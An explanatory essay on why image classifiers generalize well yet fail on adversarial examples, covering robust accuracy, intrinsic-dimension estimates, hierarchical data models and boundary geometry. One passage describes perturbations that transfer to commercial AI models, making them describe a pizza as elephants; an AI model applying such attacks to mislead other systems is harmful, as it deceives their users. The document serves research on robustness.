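# What generalization and adversarial fragility together show about the structure of natural data

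## Why good generalization and adversarial fragility seem to conflict

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on labelled examples until the outputs match the labels. These networks correctly label nearly all new pictures of a familiar kind. Yet for almost any picture that an ordinary network gets right, someone who knows the network can compute a change, too faint to notice, that makes the answer wrong. Researchers have known both facts since 2013. They matter for security, and they also matter for theory because both depend partly on what natural images and text are like. Together they may therefore reveal something about the structure of natural data that neither reveals alone.

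### The basic terms

A *data distribution* gives the probability of each possible pair of an input and its correct label. Engineers can't inspect it directly and have only a sample from it. They tune the network on one part of the sample, the *training set*, and measure its accuracy on a part they held back, the *test set*. *Generalization* means accuracy on new examples from the same distribution, which accuracy on the test set estimates. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes the *generalization gap* as the difference between a network's average penalty for errors over the whole distribution and its average penalty over the training set.

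Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the *input dimension* is 3,072. Each value has 256 possible levels, so there are roughly 10 to the power 7,398 possible images. The training photographs are a tiny fraction of these, so a network that does well on the test set must be relying on regularities that the training and test photographs share.

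An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model's answer becomes wrong while a person's stays the same. Two measures of the size of the change are common. The L∞ ("L-infinity") size is the largest change to any single input value, and the L2 size is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual limits for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2.

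These limits allow quite different changes. Under the L∞ limit, all 3,072 values can change at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 steps. A change that uses this whole allowance has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, far over the L2 limit of 0.5. The L2 limit allows one value to change by half its range if the others stay fixed, which the L∞ limit forbids.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst change within the limit. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with correct label $y$, a change $\delta$ and a limit $\varepsilon$:

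$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Pr\big[\, f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

This is hard to compute because of the words "for every". Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, that the exact figure generally cannot be computed. Researchers instead run attacks, which are programs that search for a damaging change, and count the images on which every attack fails. That count is an upper bound, since a stronger attack might succeed on some of those images.

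*Transfer* occurs when a perturbation made for one model works against another. *Adversarial training* is training on worst-case perturbed inputs, either instead of the original inputs or alongside them.

A single network can generalize well and still be adversarially fragile. Croce and colleagues' baseline is a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. It classifies 94.78% of the test images correctly, but its robust accuracy is 0.0% at both the L∞ and L2 limits. These robust accuracies are upper bounds, and because they are already zero, a stronger attack could not lower them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still uses a network with these same scores as its standard example of fragility.

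### How the puzzle arose

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered the effect in deep networks and gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They had expected a network that recognizes objects well to be stable under tiny changes, since a tiny change does not turn one object into another. To test this, they searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network return a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and a penalty for not giving the wrong label, adjusting the weight until the label flipped. They found such a change for every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a series of randomly picked photographs "ostrich" after changes that were hard to see.

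Their experiments on handwritten digits show how much more damaging these changes are than random noise. One small network had a test error of 1.64%. Deliberately chosen changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on the same digits, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5%.

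Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether the weak spots were accidents of one training run. They split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Changes made to fool a network from one half fooled a network from the other half only 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of comparable size. When the changes were enlarged to size 0.1, they fooled it 43% of the time, against 2.7% for noise of that size. The two networks shared no training images, so even this partial transfer is hard to explain if each had merely picked up quirks of its own sample.

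The effect persists in much larger systems. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, an October 2026 paper on attacks that transfer to commercial models, includes an altered photograph of a pizza that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described in terms of elephants.

In their closing discussion, Szegedy and colleagues asked, "if the network can generalize well, how can it be confused" by inputs that look just like ordinary ones? They suggested that adversarial inputs might have such low probability that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test case, much as the rational numbers are dense among the reals. They added that they did not know how often such inputs occur.

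Half of the guess turned out to be wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved an image step by step along one well-chosen direction and found that the network misclassified it over long, unbroken stretches. Adversarial inputs therefore form broad regions, and the comparison with the rational numbers fails. Isolated errors would also make transfer hard to explain, since two separately trained networks would have no obvious reason to share them. The other half of the guess, that these inputs rarely occur in natural data, still stands and is enough to remove the contradiction.

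### An average and a worst case

Let $E$ be the set of all inputs that the network labels wrongly. A test accuracy of 94.78% means that natural data falls in $E$ about 5.2% of the time. Now suppose, as the size limits are meant to ensure, that the correct label stays the same everywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of a natural image. An image then fails the robustness test exactly when some member of $E$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of it. If $E_\varepsilon$ stands for all inputs within that distance of $E$:

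$$\text{test accuracy} = 1 - \Pr[E], \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = 1 - \Pr[E_\varepsilon]$$

For the WideResNet, the first probability is about 0.05 and the second is about 1. The definitions allow this. Test accuracy is an average over the distribution, so it limits how much probability $E$ carries, but not how much space $E$ takes up or how close $E$ is to other inputs. Robust accuracy depends on the worst case in each input's neighbourhood, and most of that neighbourhood may consist of inputs that never occur naturally.

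As a toy example, suppose that the inputs are whole numbers, that only multiples of ten occur naturally, and that moving 1 away from a multiple of ten doesn't change the correct label. A classifier that is right on every multiple of ten and wrong on every other number has a test accuracy of 100%, but its robust accuracy is 0% if an adversary can change each input by at most 1. A larger test set would not reveal the errors, because it would only contain more multiples of ten.

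Good generalization and adversarial fragility seem to conflict only if we assume that a network that classifies an image correctly will also classify very similar images correctly. Szegedy and colleagues described this as a smoothness assumption, which many older learning methods build in. The assumption is reasonable for the correct labels, but their experiments showed that it is false for the networks.

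Croce and colleagues also report accuracy on common corruptions, a middle case between the average over natural images and the worst case. Common corruptions are visible kinds of damage that can happen to an image without anyone targeting the network. Averaged over types and severities, the same WideResNet scores 73.46%. This 21-point loss shows that unfamiliar images do affect the network, but its accuracy stays far above zero, even though the corruptions are visible and the adversarial changes are not. The loss of accuracy depends mostly on which change is made, and much less on how large the change is.

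### What follows about data

The 94.78% and the 0% each reflect more than the photographs. Robust accuracy depends on the data, the learner (the network together with its training method) and the measure of distance. In the toy case, changing any one of them changes the outcome. If the limit is lowered to one half, robust accuracy rises to 100%. It also rises to 100% if the limit stays at 1 but the classifier is replaced with one that is also right on the neighbouring numbers, and test accuracy stays the same. If the neighbouring numbers occur naturally, the original classifier's test accuracy collapses, which makes its fault visible.

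Real experiments also show, if less cleanly, that the learner matters. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit reaches 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% ordinary accuracy, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. The WideResNet scored zero on the same test images at the same limit, so the photographs alone cannot explain its score. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the ranking allows models that train on extra data. Still, it fits a more general point from Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, that several functions may generalize well from the same training data and that a good test score does not show which one a network has learned.

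Changing the training data can also make a network more robust. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used an already robust network to decide what to keep in each CIFAR-10 training image, then trained a new network on the modified images in the ordinary way. The new network had good accuracy on the original test images and was also fairly robust, which networks trained in the ordinary way on the original images are not. They concluded that fragility is in part a property of the dataset. This conclusion calls for some caution because the modified images partly reflect what the robust network had learned, as well as the original photographs.

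Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simple mathematical case in which each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. The way the data varies defines a distance measure, which counts a change as large if it is in a direction where the data varies little. Fragility comes from the mismatch between this measure and the Euclidean length that limits the attacker. For a fixed total amount of variation, fragility is lowest when the cloud varies equally in every direction. People choose which changes count as "small", and their choice need not match how natural data varies.

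A claim about natural data therefore has to hold the learner and the distance measure fixed, or vary them and show that the result survives. One network's fragility is weak evidence about images. Finding that every kind of learner tested is fragile on one set of images, and much less so on another, would be much stronger evidence. Transfer is roughly this kind of evidence, because networks with different designs and training samples share weak directions, although most of them are also trained in much the same way. Likewise, good generalization shows that the data contains regularities that suit a particular learner's inductive biases, but not what those regularities are. Jason Jo and Yoshua Bengio raised this problem when they asked how a network without high-level concepts could generalize at all.

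### Four accounts

Salvatore and colleagues reviewed the explanations on offer and found no consensus. Four of them make distinct claims about data.

- **Few dimensions.** Natural data varies in only a few independent ways, so a network can learn them from a modest sample while training leaves its response to all other changes unchecked.
- **Unseen predictive patterns.** Ilyas and colleagues argue that natural images contain patterns which really do predict the label but which people do not notice and a tiny change can reverse.
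- **High-dimensional geometry.** In a space of thousands of dimensions, even a small set of errors may lie close to almost every input, though *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes a reply: fragility is avoidable if each class is concentrated in a small enough region.
- **Compressible regularities.** Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, so a network adopts whichever patterns save more bits than they cost to state, dependable or not.

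These accounts can be true together, and Ilyas and colleagues say their findings leave room for other causes. Another possible cause is how the network stores features. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows in synthetic settings that storing more features than a network has dimensions is enough to make it fragile, because the features overlap and small changes to several of them can add up to a large error in another.

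## How few ways natural data varies, and how that helps learning

The few-dimensions account rests on the claim that natural data varies in far fewer independent ways than its number of input values would allow. For example, when a person turns their head between two photographs, thousands of pixel values change together, and one number, the angle of the head, describes the whole change. Researchers can check this claim, at least roughly, by measurement.

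### The manifold hypothesis and its weaker forms

A *manifold* of dimension $d$ is a set of points that looks like flat $d$-dimensional space close up around every point. The Earth's surface is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space because, although it curves, two numbers fix a position on any local map. The *manifold hypothesis* is that data such as images lies on unknown low-dimensional manifolds inside the input space (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025, *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*). For CIFAR-10, the input dimension $D$ is 3,072, and the manifold's dimension $d$, called the *intrinsic dimension*, would be much smaller. The other $D-d$ directions at each image, along which natural images hardly vary, are *off-manifold*.

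In its classic form the hypothesis assumes a single manifold, and therefore one value of $d$ for all the data. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, find this too strict, since a handwritten 8 probably takes more numbers to describe than a handwritten 1. They propose that the region where data can occur consists of separate pieces:

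$$\text{supp}(P) = \bigsqcup_{\ell} \overline{\mathcal{M}_\ell}, \qquad \dim \mathcal{M}_\ell = d_\ell$$

Here $P$ is the data distribution, each $\mathcal{M}_\ell$ is a connected manifold (the bar adds its edge), and the dimensions $d_\ell$ may differ.

A weaker claim, which doesn't require the data to lie on a surface, is that the data varies a lot along a few directions and less and less along the rest. Natural images are a well-known example. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, and the average power of a wave with spatial frequency $f$ falls roughly as $1/f^2$. The number of different waves near frequency $f$ grows in proportion to $f$, so each doubling of frequency adds about the same total variance, spread over four times as many waves as the previous doubling. In a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, this rule puts slightly more than half of the variance (leaving overall brightness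 aside) into 48 of about 1,000 waves. The power never quite reaches zero at high frequencies, so the $1/f^2$ law alone doesn't imply that the data lies on a manifold.

### Three estimates of dimension

*Principal component analysis* starts by subtracting the average image from every image. It then computes the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of input values varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions in input space, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_D$ are the variances along them. The estimate is the smallest number of directions that holds a chosen share of the total variance:

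$$k_{90} = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{j \le k} \lambda_j \ \ge\ 0.9 \sum_{j \le D} \lambda_j \Big\}$$

The number for CIFAR-10 is 98, according to Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Raising the share to 95% increases it to 216, so the number depends a good deal on the threshold.

Counting principal components also overestimates how many ways data varies when the data is curved. For example, if pictures show one white pixel that can sit at any of 32 places in a row, one number describes each picture. But the pictures vary equally along 31 perpendicular directions, and it takes 28 of those directions to reach 90% of the variance. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018) notes more generally that a linear count like this can be as large as the input dimension if the factors of variation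 are entangled enough.

The *participation ratio* uses the same eigenvalues but needs no threshold:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The participation ratio of the covariance eigenvalues, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, equals $k$ if $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Squaring gives the largest eigenvalues most of the weight, so a long tail of small ones counts for less. If one direction has variance 10 and ninety others have variance 0.1 each, it takes 72 principal components to reach 90% of the variance, while the participation ratio is 3.6. The ratio also overcounts on curved data, and gives 31 for the white pixel. Salvatore and colleagues measured a ratio of about 10 for single CIFAR-10 classes.

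The *two-nearest-neighbour* method of Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, copes with curvature because it uses only very short distances. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from a data point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let $\mu = r_2/r_1$. The volume of a ball grows as $r^d$. If points lie with even density around the chosen one, the volume of the inner ball and the volume of the shell between the two neighbours are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. The density cancels from their ratio, which is $\mu^d - 1$, and this leaves

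$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\frac{\log(1 - F(\mu))}{\log \mu}$$

where $F(\mu)$ is the share of points whose ratio is at most $\mu$. The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$. At $d = 2$ the second neighbour is typically 41% farther away than the first, and at $d = 20$ only 3.5%.

To estimate the dimension, one computes $\mu$ for every point, sorts the values, and takes $F$ at the $i$-th of $N$ values to be $i/N$. The estimate is the slope of a line through the origin fitted to $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$. Facco and colleagues drop the largest 10% of the ratios because they make the fit unstable. With 2,500 points, they obtained 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a rolled-up sheet.

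Sharp edges in the data push the dimension estimate up. Noise does too, especially at small scales. For a flat sheet with slight noise in 20 other directions, Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2 from about 1,000 points, but larger samples gave higher values because neighbouring points were close enough for the noise to affect the estimate. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise. Small samples of high-dimensional data push the estimate down. Salvatore and colleagues note that the sample must grow exponentially with $d$ to avoid this, and they treat their values, about 20 for single CIFAR-10 classes, as lower bounds.

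### How far to trust the numbers

The best-known estimates come from Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. Their maximum-likelihood method uses the distances $T_1, \dots, T_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\hat d_k = \frac{k-1}{\sum_{j<k} \big(\log T_k - \log T_j\big)}$$

They averaged the inverses of these local values over the dataset and inverted the result. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 values per image in their version, this gave estimates that rose from 26 to 43 as $k$ increased from 3 to 20.

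They also tested the method on pictures from an image generator, where the true dimension can't exceed the number of inputs left free to vary. With 10 free inputs, the estimates for one dog breed settled near 10. But with 64 or 128 free inputs and 10,000 pictures, they stayed between about 20 and 32. When they added random noise of 2,560 dimensions to CIFAR-10, the estimate rose only to between 136 and 197. So the true dimension of ImageNet could be 100 or more, even though the estimate is 40.

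Newer methods give higher estimates. Some use a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. If one adds noise of size $\sigma$ to data on a $d$-dimensional surface in $D$-dimensional space, the probability density on the surface falls in proportion to $\sigma^{-(D-d)}$, because the noise spreads the data over the other $D-d$ directions. Leung and colleagues discuss an estimator that finds $d$ from this rate, though they note that its original proof covered only flat surfaces. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites results from a related method for MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, which give 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9.

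| Images | Method | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all classes | principal components, 90% of variance | 98 | Melamed and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, all classes | maximum likelihood | 13–26 | Pope and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, all classes | two nearest neighbours | 11 | Pope and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, all classes | GeoMLE, a variant that allows for curvature | 96 | Pope and colleagues |
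| CIFAR-10, single classes | participation ratio | about 10 | Salvatore and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, single classes | two nearest neighbours | about 20 | Salvatore and colleagues |
| MNIST, all digits | maximum likelihood | 7–13 | Pope and colleagues |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 9 | diffusion model | 66 and 152 | *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo* |

The values of 11 and 20 can't both be right, since a whole dataset cannot have fewer dimensions than its parts. The estimates still agree on the order of magnitude. Every method gives natural images a dimension far below that of their input, but none determines it to within a factor of five.

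### Separate pieces and irregular points

Brown and colleagues tested whether real images form separate pieces, using generators that pass random noise through a continuous function. Such a function maps a connected region to another connected region, so if the real images form separate pieces, a single generator must put some of its output in the gaps. They trained one generator per class, with the same total computation as one generator for all classes, and scored the output by FID, a measure of distance from real images. On CIFAR-10, this improved the score from 146.7 to 133.3. Splitting the images at random instead of by class worsened it to 154.7, so the extra parameters did not cause the improvement. On CIFAR-100, the per-class generators scored worse than the single generator, which Brown and colleagues attributed to having too few images per class. They also found that estimated dimension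 varies between classes in every dataset except one, a set of house numbers.

The evidence for gaps is indirect, since two classes connected by a thin path of very rare images would probably give the same scores. In *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, Fan and Yezzi (2018) suspect that a single category contains many small, unconnected groups of images. They argue for this but do not measure it.

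For text, the sharpest test uses the token embeddings of language models. A model splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and first replaces each one with a list of numbers, its *embedding*. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) counted how many tokens have embeddings within distance $r$ of a given token's embedding. On a $d$-dimensional manifold this count grows as $r^d$, so its logarithm plotted against $\log r$ should be a straight line of slope $d$. A significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold at that token. They found such changes at 68 of 50,257 tokens in GPT-2, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma-7B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral-7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia-6.9B.

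That is only about one token in a thousand, but a smooth manifold cannot have even one such point unless it bends more sharply there than the test assumes. The estimated local dimension also varies widely. At small distances in GPT-2, it is 20 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 531 or more for another quarter. Some irregular tokens, such as "monitor" and "affect", have several meanings or grammatical roles, which suggests that language itself causes some of the irregularity. But Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary and still differ in which tokens are irregular, so training must account for part of the pattern.

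Tulchinskii and colleagues (2023) studied running text rather than the embeddings of a vocabulary. In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, they used a language model to turn each passage into a cloud of vectors, and estimated that these clouds have an intrinsic dimension of about 9 for human writing in several alphabetic languages and about 7 for Chinese. Robinson and colleagues distrust a single figure like this when the local dimension varies so much.

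### Why dimension matters for learning

A simple way to label a new image is to copy the label of a similar training image, which works only if a similar one exists. For $N$ points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional cube of side 1, the typical spacing between neighbours scales as $N^{-1/d}$. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10:

- at $d = 2$, the spacing is 0.0045;
- at $d = 20$, it is 0.58;
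- at $d = 3{,}072$, it is 0.996.

These scalings leave out constant factors. At the full input dimension, 50,000 images reduce the spacing by less than half a percent compared with a single image. Halving the spacing would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images, a number with 925 digits, whereas at 20 dimensions it would take about a million times as many.

Pope and colleagues tested whether the number of training images a classifier needs depends on intrinsic dimension rather than pixel count. They generated 32 by 32 pixel pictures of two dog breeds with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs, and trained classifiers to tell the breeds apart. With more free inputs, the classifiers needed more training images to reach a given error. Resizing the pictures with 128 free inputs to widths from 16 to 256 pixels made almost no difference to the number needed. This is the easiest case for the claim, because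 enlarging a picture by copying pixels adds no new variation. Real datasets with higher intrinsic dimension also generally needed more training images, but the order sometimes changed when training sets were small, and the team concluded that dimension is one influence among several. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) reports a similar result for generation. With 1,000 to 10,000 training images of equal size, a diffusion model consistently did much better on 10-dimensional data than on 100-dimensional data.

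A falling variance spectrum can help learning even without a manifold. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) solved a model in which the variance spectrum of the data falls as a power law. As the dataset and model grow, the test error also falls as a power law, until the spectrum ends and the error levels off.

### Why low dimension is not enough

A spacing of 0.58 is still very coarse, and reducing it to 0.1 at $d = 20$ would take $10^{20}$ images. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) make the same argument about ImageNet in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. They take its dimension as about 50 and estimate that an unstructured task would need some $10^{20}$ examples, while ImageNet has about $10^7$. Networks still learn to classify its images, so the relation between images and labels must have structure beyond low dimension.

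One possible explanation is that the function to be learned is smooth. If it has $s$ bounded derivatives, halving the error takes roughly $2^{d/s}$ times as much data. At $d = 20$, that factor is about a million for $s = 1$ but only 2 for $s = 20$. But Cagnetta and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that real labels have twenty bounded derivatives. They add that older kernel methods, which compare inputs by a fixed measure of similarity, can exploit smoothness and low dimension together. Deep networks beat those methods on many benchmarks, so they must be exploiting something else.

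Locality also helps. If the answer is a sum of contributions from small patches, the amount of data a suitable network needs depends on the size of a patch rather than the size of the whole image. But in most pictures distant parts combine in ways a plain sum cannot express. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a snow leopard, whose image breaks down into features that themselves break down into further features.

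Cagnetta and colleagues built an artificial task with this nesting, called the *random hierarchy model*. Each class label can produce any of $m$ different strings of $s$ high-level features. Each feature can produce any of $m$ strings of $s$ lower-level features, and so on for $L$ levels, which gives an input of $s^L$ symbols. The rules are chosen at random and then stay fixed, and no string has two possible parents. Strings with the same parent are called *synonyms*.

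Suppose there are 8 classes, 8 symbols per level, $m = 8$, $s = 2$ and $L = 5$. An input then has 32 symbols, and all $8^{32}$ possible inputs, about $8 \times 10^{28}$, are valid, so the data isn't confined to a lower-dimensional manifold. The task isn't smooth either, because changing one symbol can change the correct label. Yet in the experiments of Cagnetta and colleagues, deep networks needed only about $n_c m^L$ examples, where $n_c$ is the number of classes, which is 262,144 examples here. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs.

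Deep networks do this by learning the synonyms. Two synonymous strings have the same statistical relation to the label, and with enough examples that relation stands out from sampling noise. A network that treats synonyms alike has in effect replaced each pair of symbols with its parent. Repeating this at each level shortens the input from 32 symbols to 16, then 8, and finally to the label. Each level of hidden choices weakens the statistical signal, which multiplies the amount of data needed by $m$. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed that swapping synonyms stops changing their networks' internal responses at about the training size where test error drops.

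In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) have since proved that a deep convolutional network can learn such tasks from roughly $m^L$ examples. The proof assumes that the network is trained one layer at a time and that its layout already matches the hierarchy. The number of examples needed also depends on what the network is trained to predict. In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) show that a network trained to predict missing symbols needs about $v m^{L+1}$ examples to recover the hidden levels below the label, where $v$ is the number of symbols per level. A network trained to predict its own internal summaries needs about $v m^3$, however deep the hierarchy. Both figures assume that the rules exclude some strings. If every string can occur, as in the example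 above, the symbols carry no information about one another. If the strings have three symbols instead of two, and everything else stays the same, the rules allow only one string in eight at each level. Predicting missing symbols then takes about two million examples, and predicting internal summaries takes about 4,096.

Real images and text have no such tidy rules, so the argument that they share this structure relies on testing the model's predictions on real data. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes a prediction that if a diffusion model adds noise to an example and then removes it, the chance of recovering the original class should drop sharply at a critical amount of noise. Researchers also found this drop on real data.

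For text, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, dispensed with artificial grammars and measured two properties of the text itself. The correlation between tokens $n$ places apart falls as $n^{-\beta}$, and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous $n$, falls towards its limit as $n^{-\gamma}$. Sampling noise in a text of $P$ tokens is about $P^{-1/2}$, so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about $P^{1/(2\beta)}$. If it quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its avoidable error should fall as

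$$P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

The measured values give an exponent of 0.185 for TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Ten times more text should therefore cut the avoidable error by about 35% for TinyStories and 28% for Wikipedia. Transformers trained from scratch on each collection improved at rates consistent with these predictions, even though the exponents were not fitted to their learning curves. The usable distance in these tests was only a few tens of tokens, so the tests cover the structure of a few sentences and don't show whether the rule holds for long documents.

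## Why networks react to changes the data never shows

Images of handwritten digits usually have black corners. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "3" if the total is positive and "7" if it is negative. Training starts from small random weights and adjusts each weight in proportion to the value of its pixel. Black has the value zero, so if a corner pixel is black in every training image, its weight stays at its random starting value. Testing doesn't reveal this, because the corners of the test images are black too.

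An attacker can exploit these leftover weights. With 784 pixels, a common rule for setting starting weights gives them a typical size of 0.036. If 100 corner pixels are always black in the data, brightening any one of about 50 of them moves the total toward the wrong answer, and brightening all of those by 0.3 shifts it by about 0.43. Brightening 50 corner pixels at random typically shifts the total by only about 0.08, because positive and negative weights mostly cancel. The few-dimensions account explains fragility in the same way, since it holds that training corrects a network's response only along directions in which the data varies.

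### Tilting a boundary at almost no cost

A classifier's *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which its answer switches. For a linear classifier like the one above, it is a flat surface perpendicular to the vector of weights. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, worked out what happens when such a boundary tilts along a direction in which the data hardly varies. Let $v_z$ be the variance of the data in that direction, $v$ the variance in the direction the weights would otherwise point, and $\theta$ the angle by which the weights lean towards the low-variance direction. For normally distributed data, increasing the angle from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the label of this fraction of inputs:

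$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

If $v$ is 1 and $v_z$ is one millionth, increasing $\theta$ from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels. But the distance from a typical input to the boundary shrinks by a factor of 6.3, because it is proportional to $\cos\theta$. At 89 degrees the boundary is 57 times closer than at 9 degrees, and 1.8% of the labels have changed. If $v_z$ is zero, the boundary can come arbitrarily close without changing any labels. Random noise still rarely pushes an input across the boundary, because in a space of many dimensions a random change has only a tiny component perpendicular to it.

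Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had argued instead that networks are fragile because they add up their inputs in a roughly linear way, so thousands of tiny changes to a large image produce a large change in the total. Tanay and Griffin replied that the ordinary total also grows with image size. They enlarged handwritten digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size to tell 3s from 7s. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and a change of roughly 0.16 per pixel made either one fail on 99% of the test digits.

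Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilt of the boundary to overfitting. They trained support vector machines, linear classifiers that look for the widest gap between two classes, to tell 3s from 7s with different penalties on large weights. With the strongest penalty, the weights pointed within about 4 degrees of the line joining the average 3 to the average 7, and fooling the classifier took a visible change. With the weakest, the angle was about 83 degrees, and a smaller, noise-like change was enough. The weakly penalized classifier fitted its training digits almost perfectly but did worse on test digits than one with a moderate penalty.

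Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks are fragile for the same reason. But overfitting raised the test error in their own experiments, which is hard to reconcile with networks that generalize very well. Their results also suggest another possible cause. The weights never tilted along directions in which the digits did not vary at all. A support vector machine's weights are a combination of training images, so they have no component in those directions. A neural network, however, starts with random weights in every direction, including those.

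### A boundary that follows the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, extended the picture to curved boundaries. The data can be pictured as red and blue points on a flat sheet halfway up a box. When they trained a two-layer network on data like this, the boundary ran almost parallel to the sheet, just below the red points and just above the blue ones, rather than separating the colours with vertical walls as one might expect. Each point was a short vertical step from the boundary, even if the nearest point of the other colour was far away.

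*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* describes training as two stages. In the *clinging* stage, corrections pull the decision boundary towards the sheet on which the data lies, wherever points are on the wrong side of the boundary. In the *dimpling* stage, the boundary bends slightly up or down around groups of points to get their labels right. If the network's output changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the sheet, shallow dimples are enough, which makes this stage easier but also puts adversarial examples very close to the data. Because the adversarial change is perpendicular to the sheet, it looks like noise and doesn't make a cat look more like any other natural object.

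Nobody can draw this boundary for real images, so Shamir and colleagues tested the idea indirectly. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it, and treated the images it could produce as the manifold. They attacked ordinary classifiers with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes many small steps in whatever direction most damages the answer while staying within a size limit. Some attacks could use only directions along the manifold, and others only directions perpendicular to it. Shamir and colleagues report these average L2 distances to an adversarial example, along with the share of an unrestricted attack's effect that came from its on-manifold part:

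| Images | Manifold and input dimension | Off-manifold distance | On-manifold distance | On-manifold share of effect | Share if all directions counted alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 8% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 4% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 2% | 2% |

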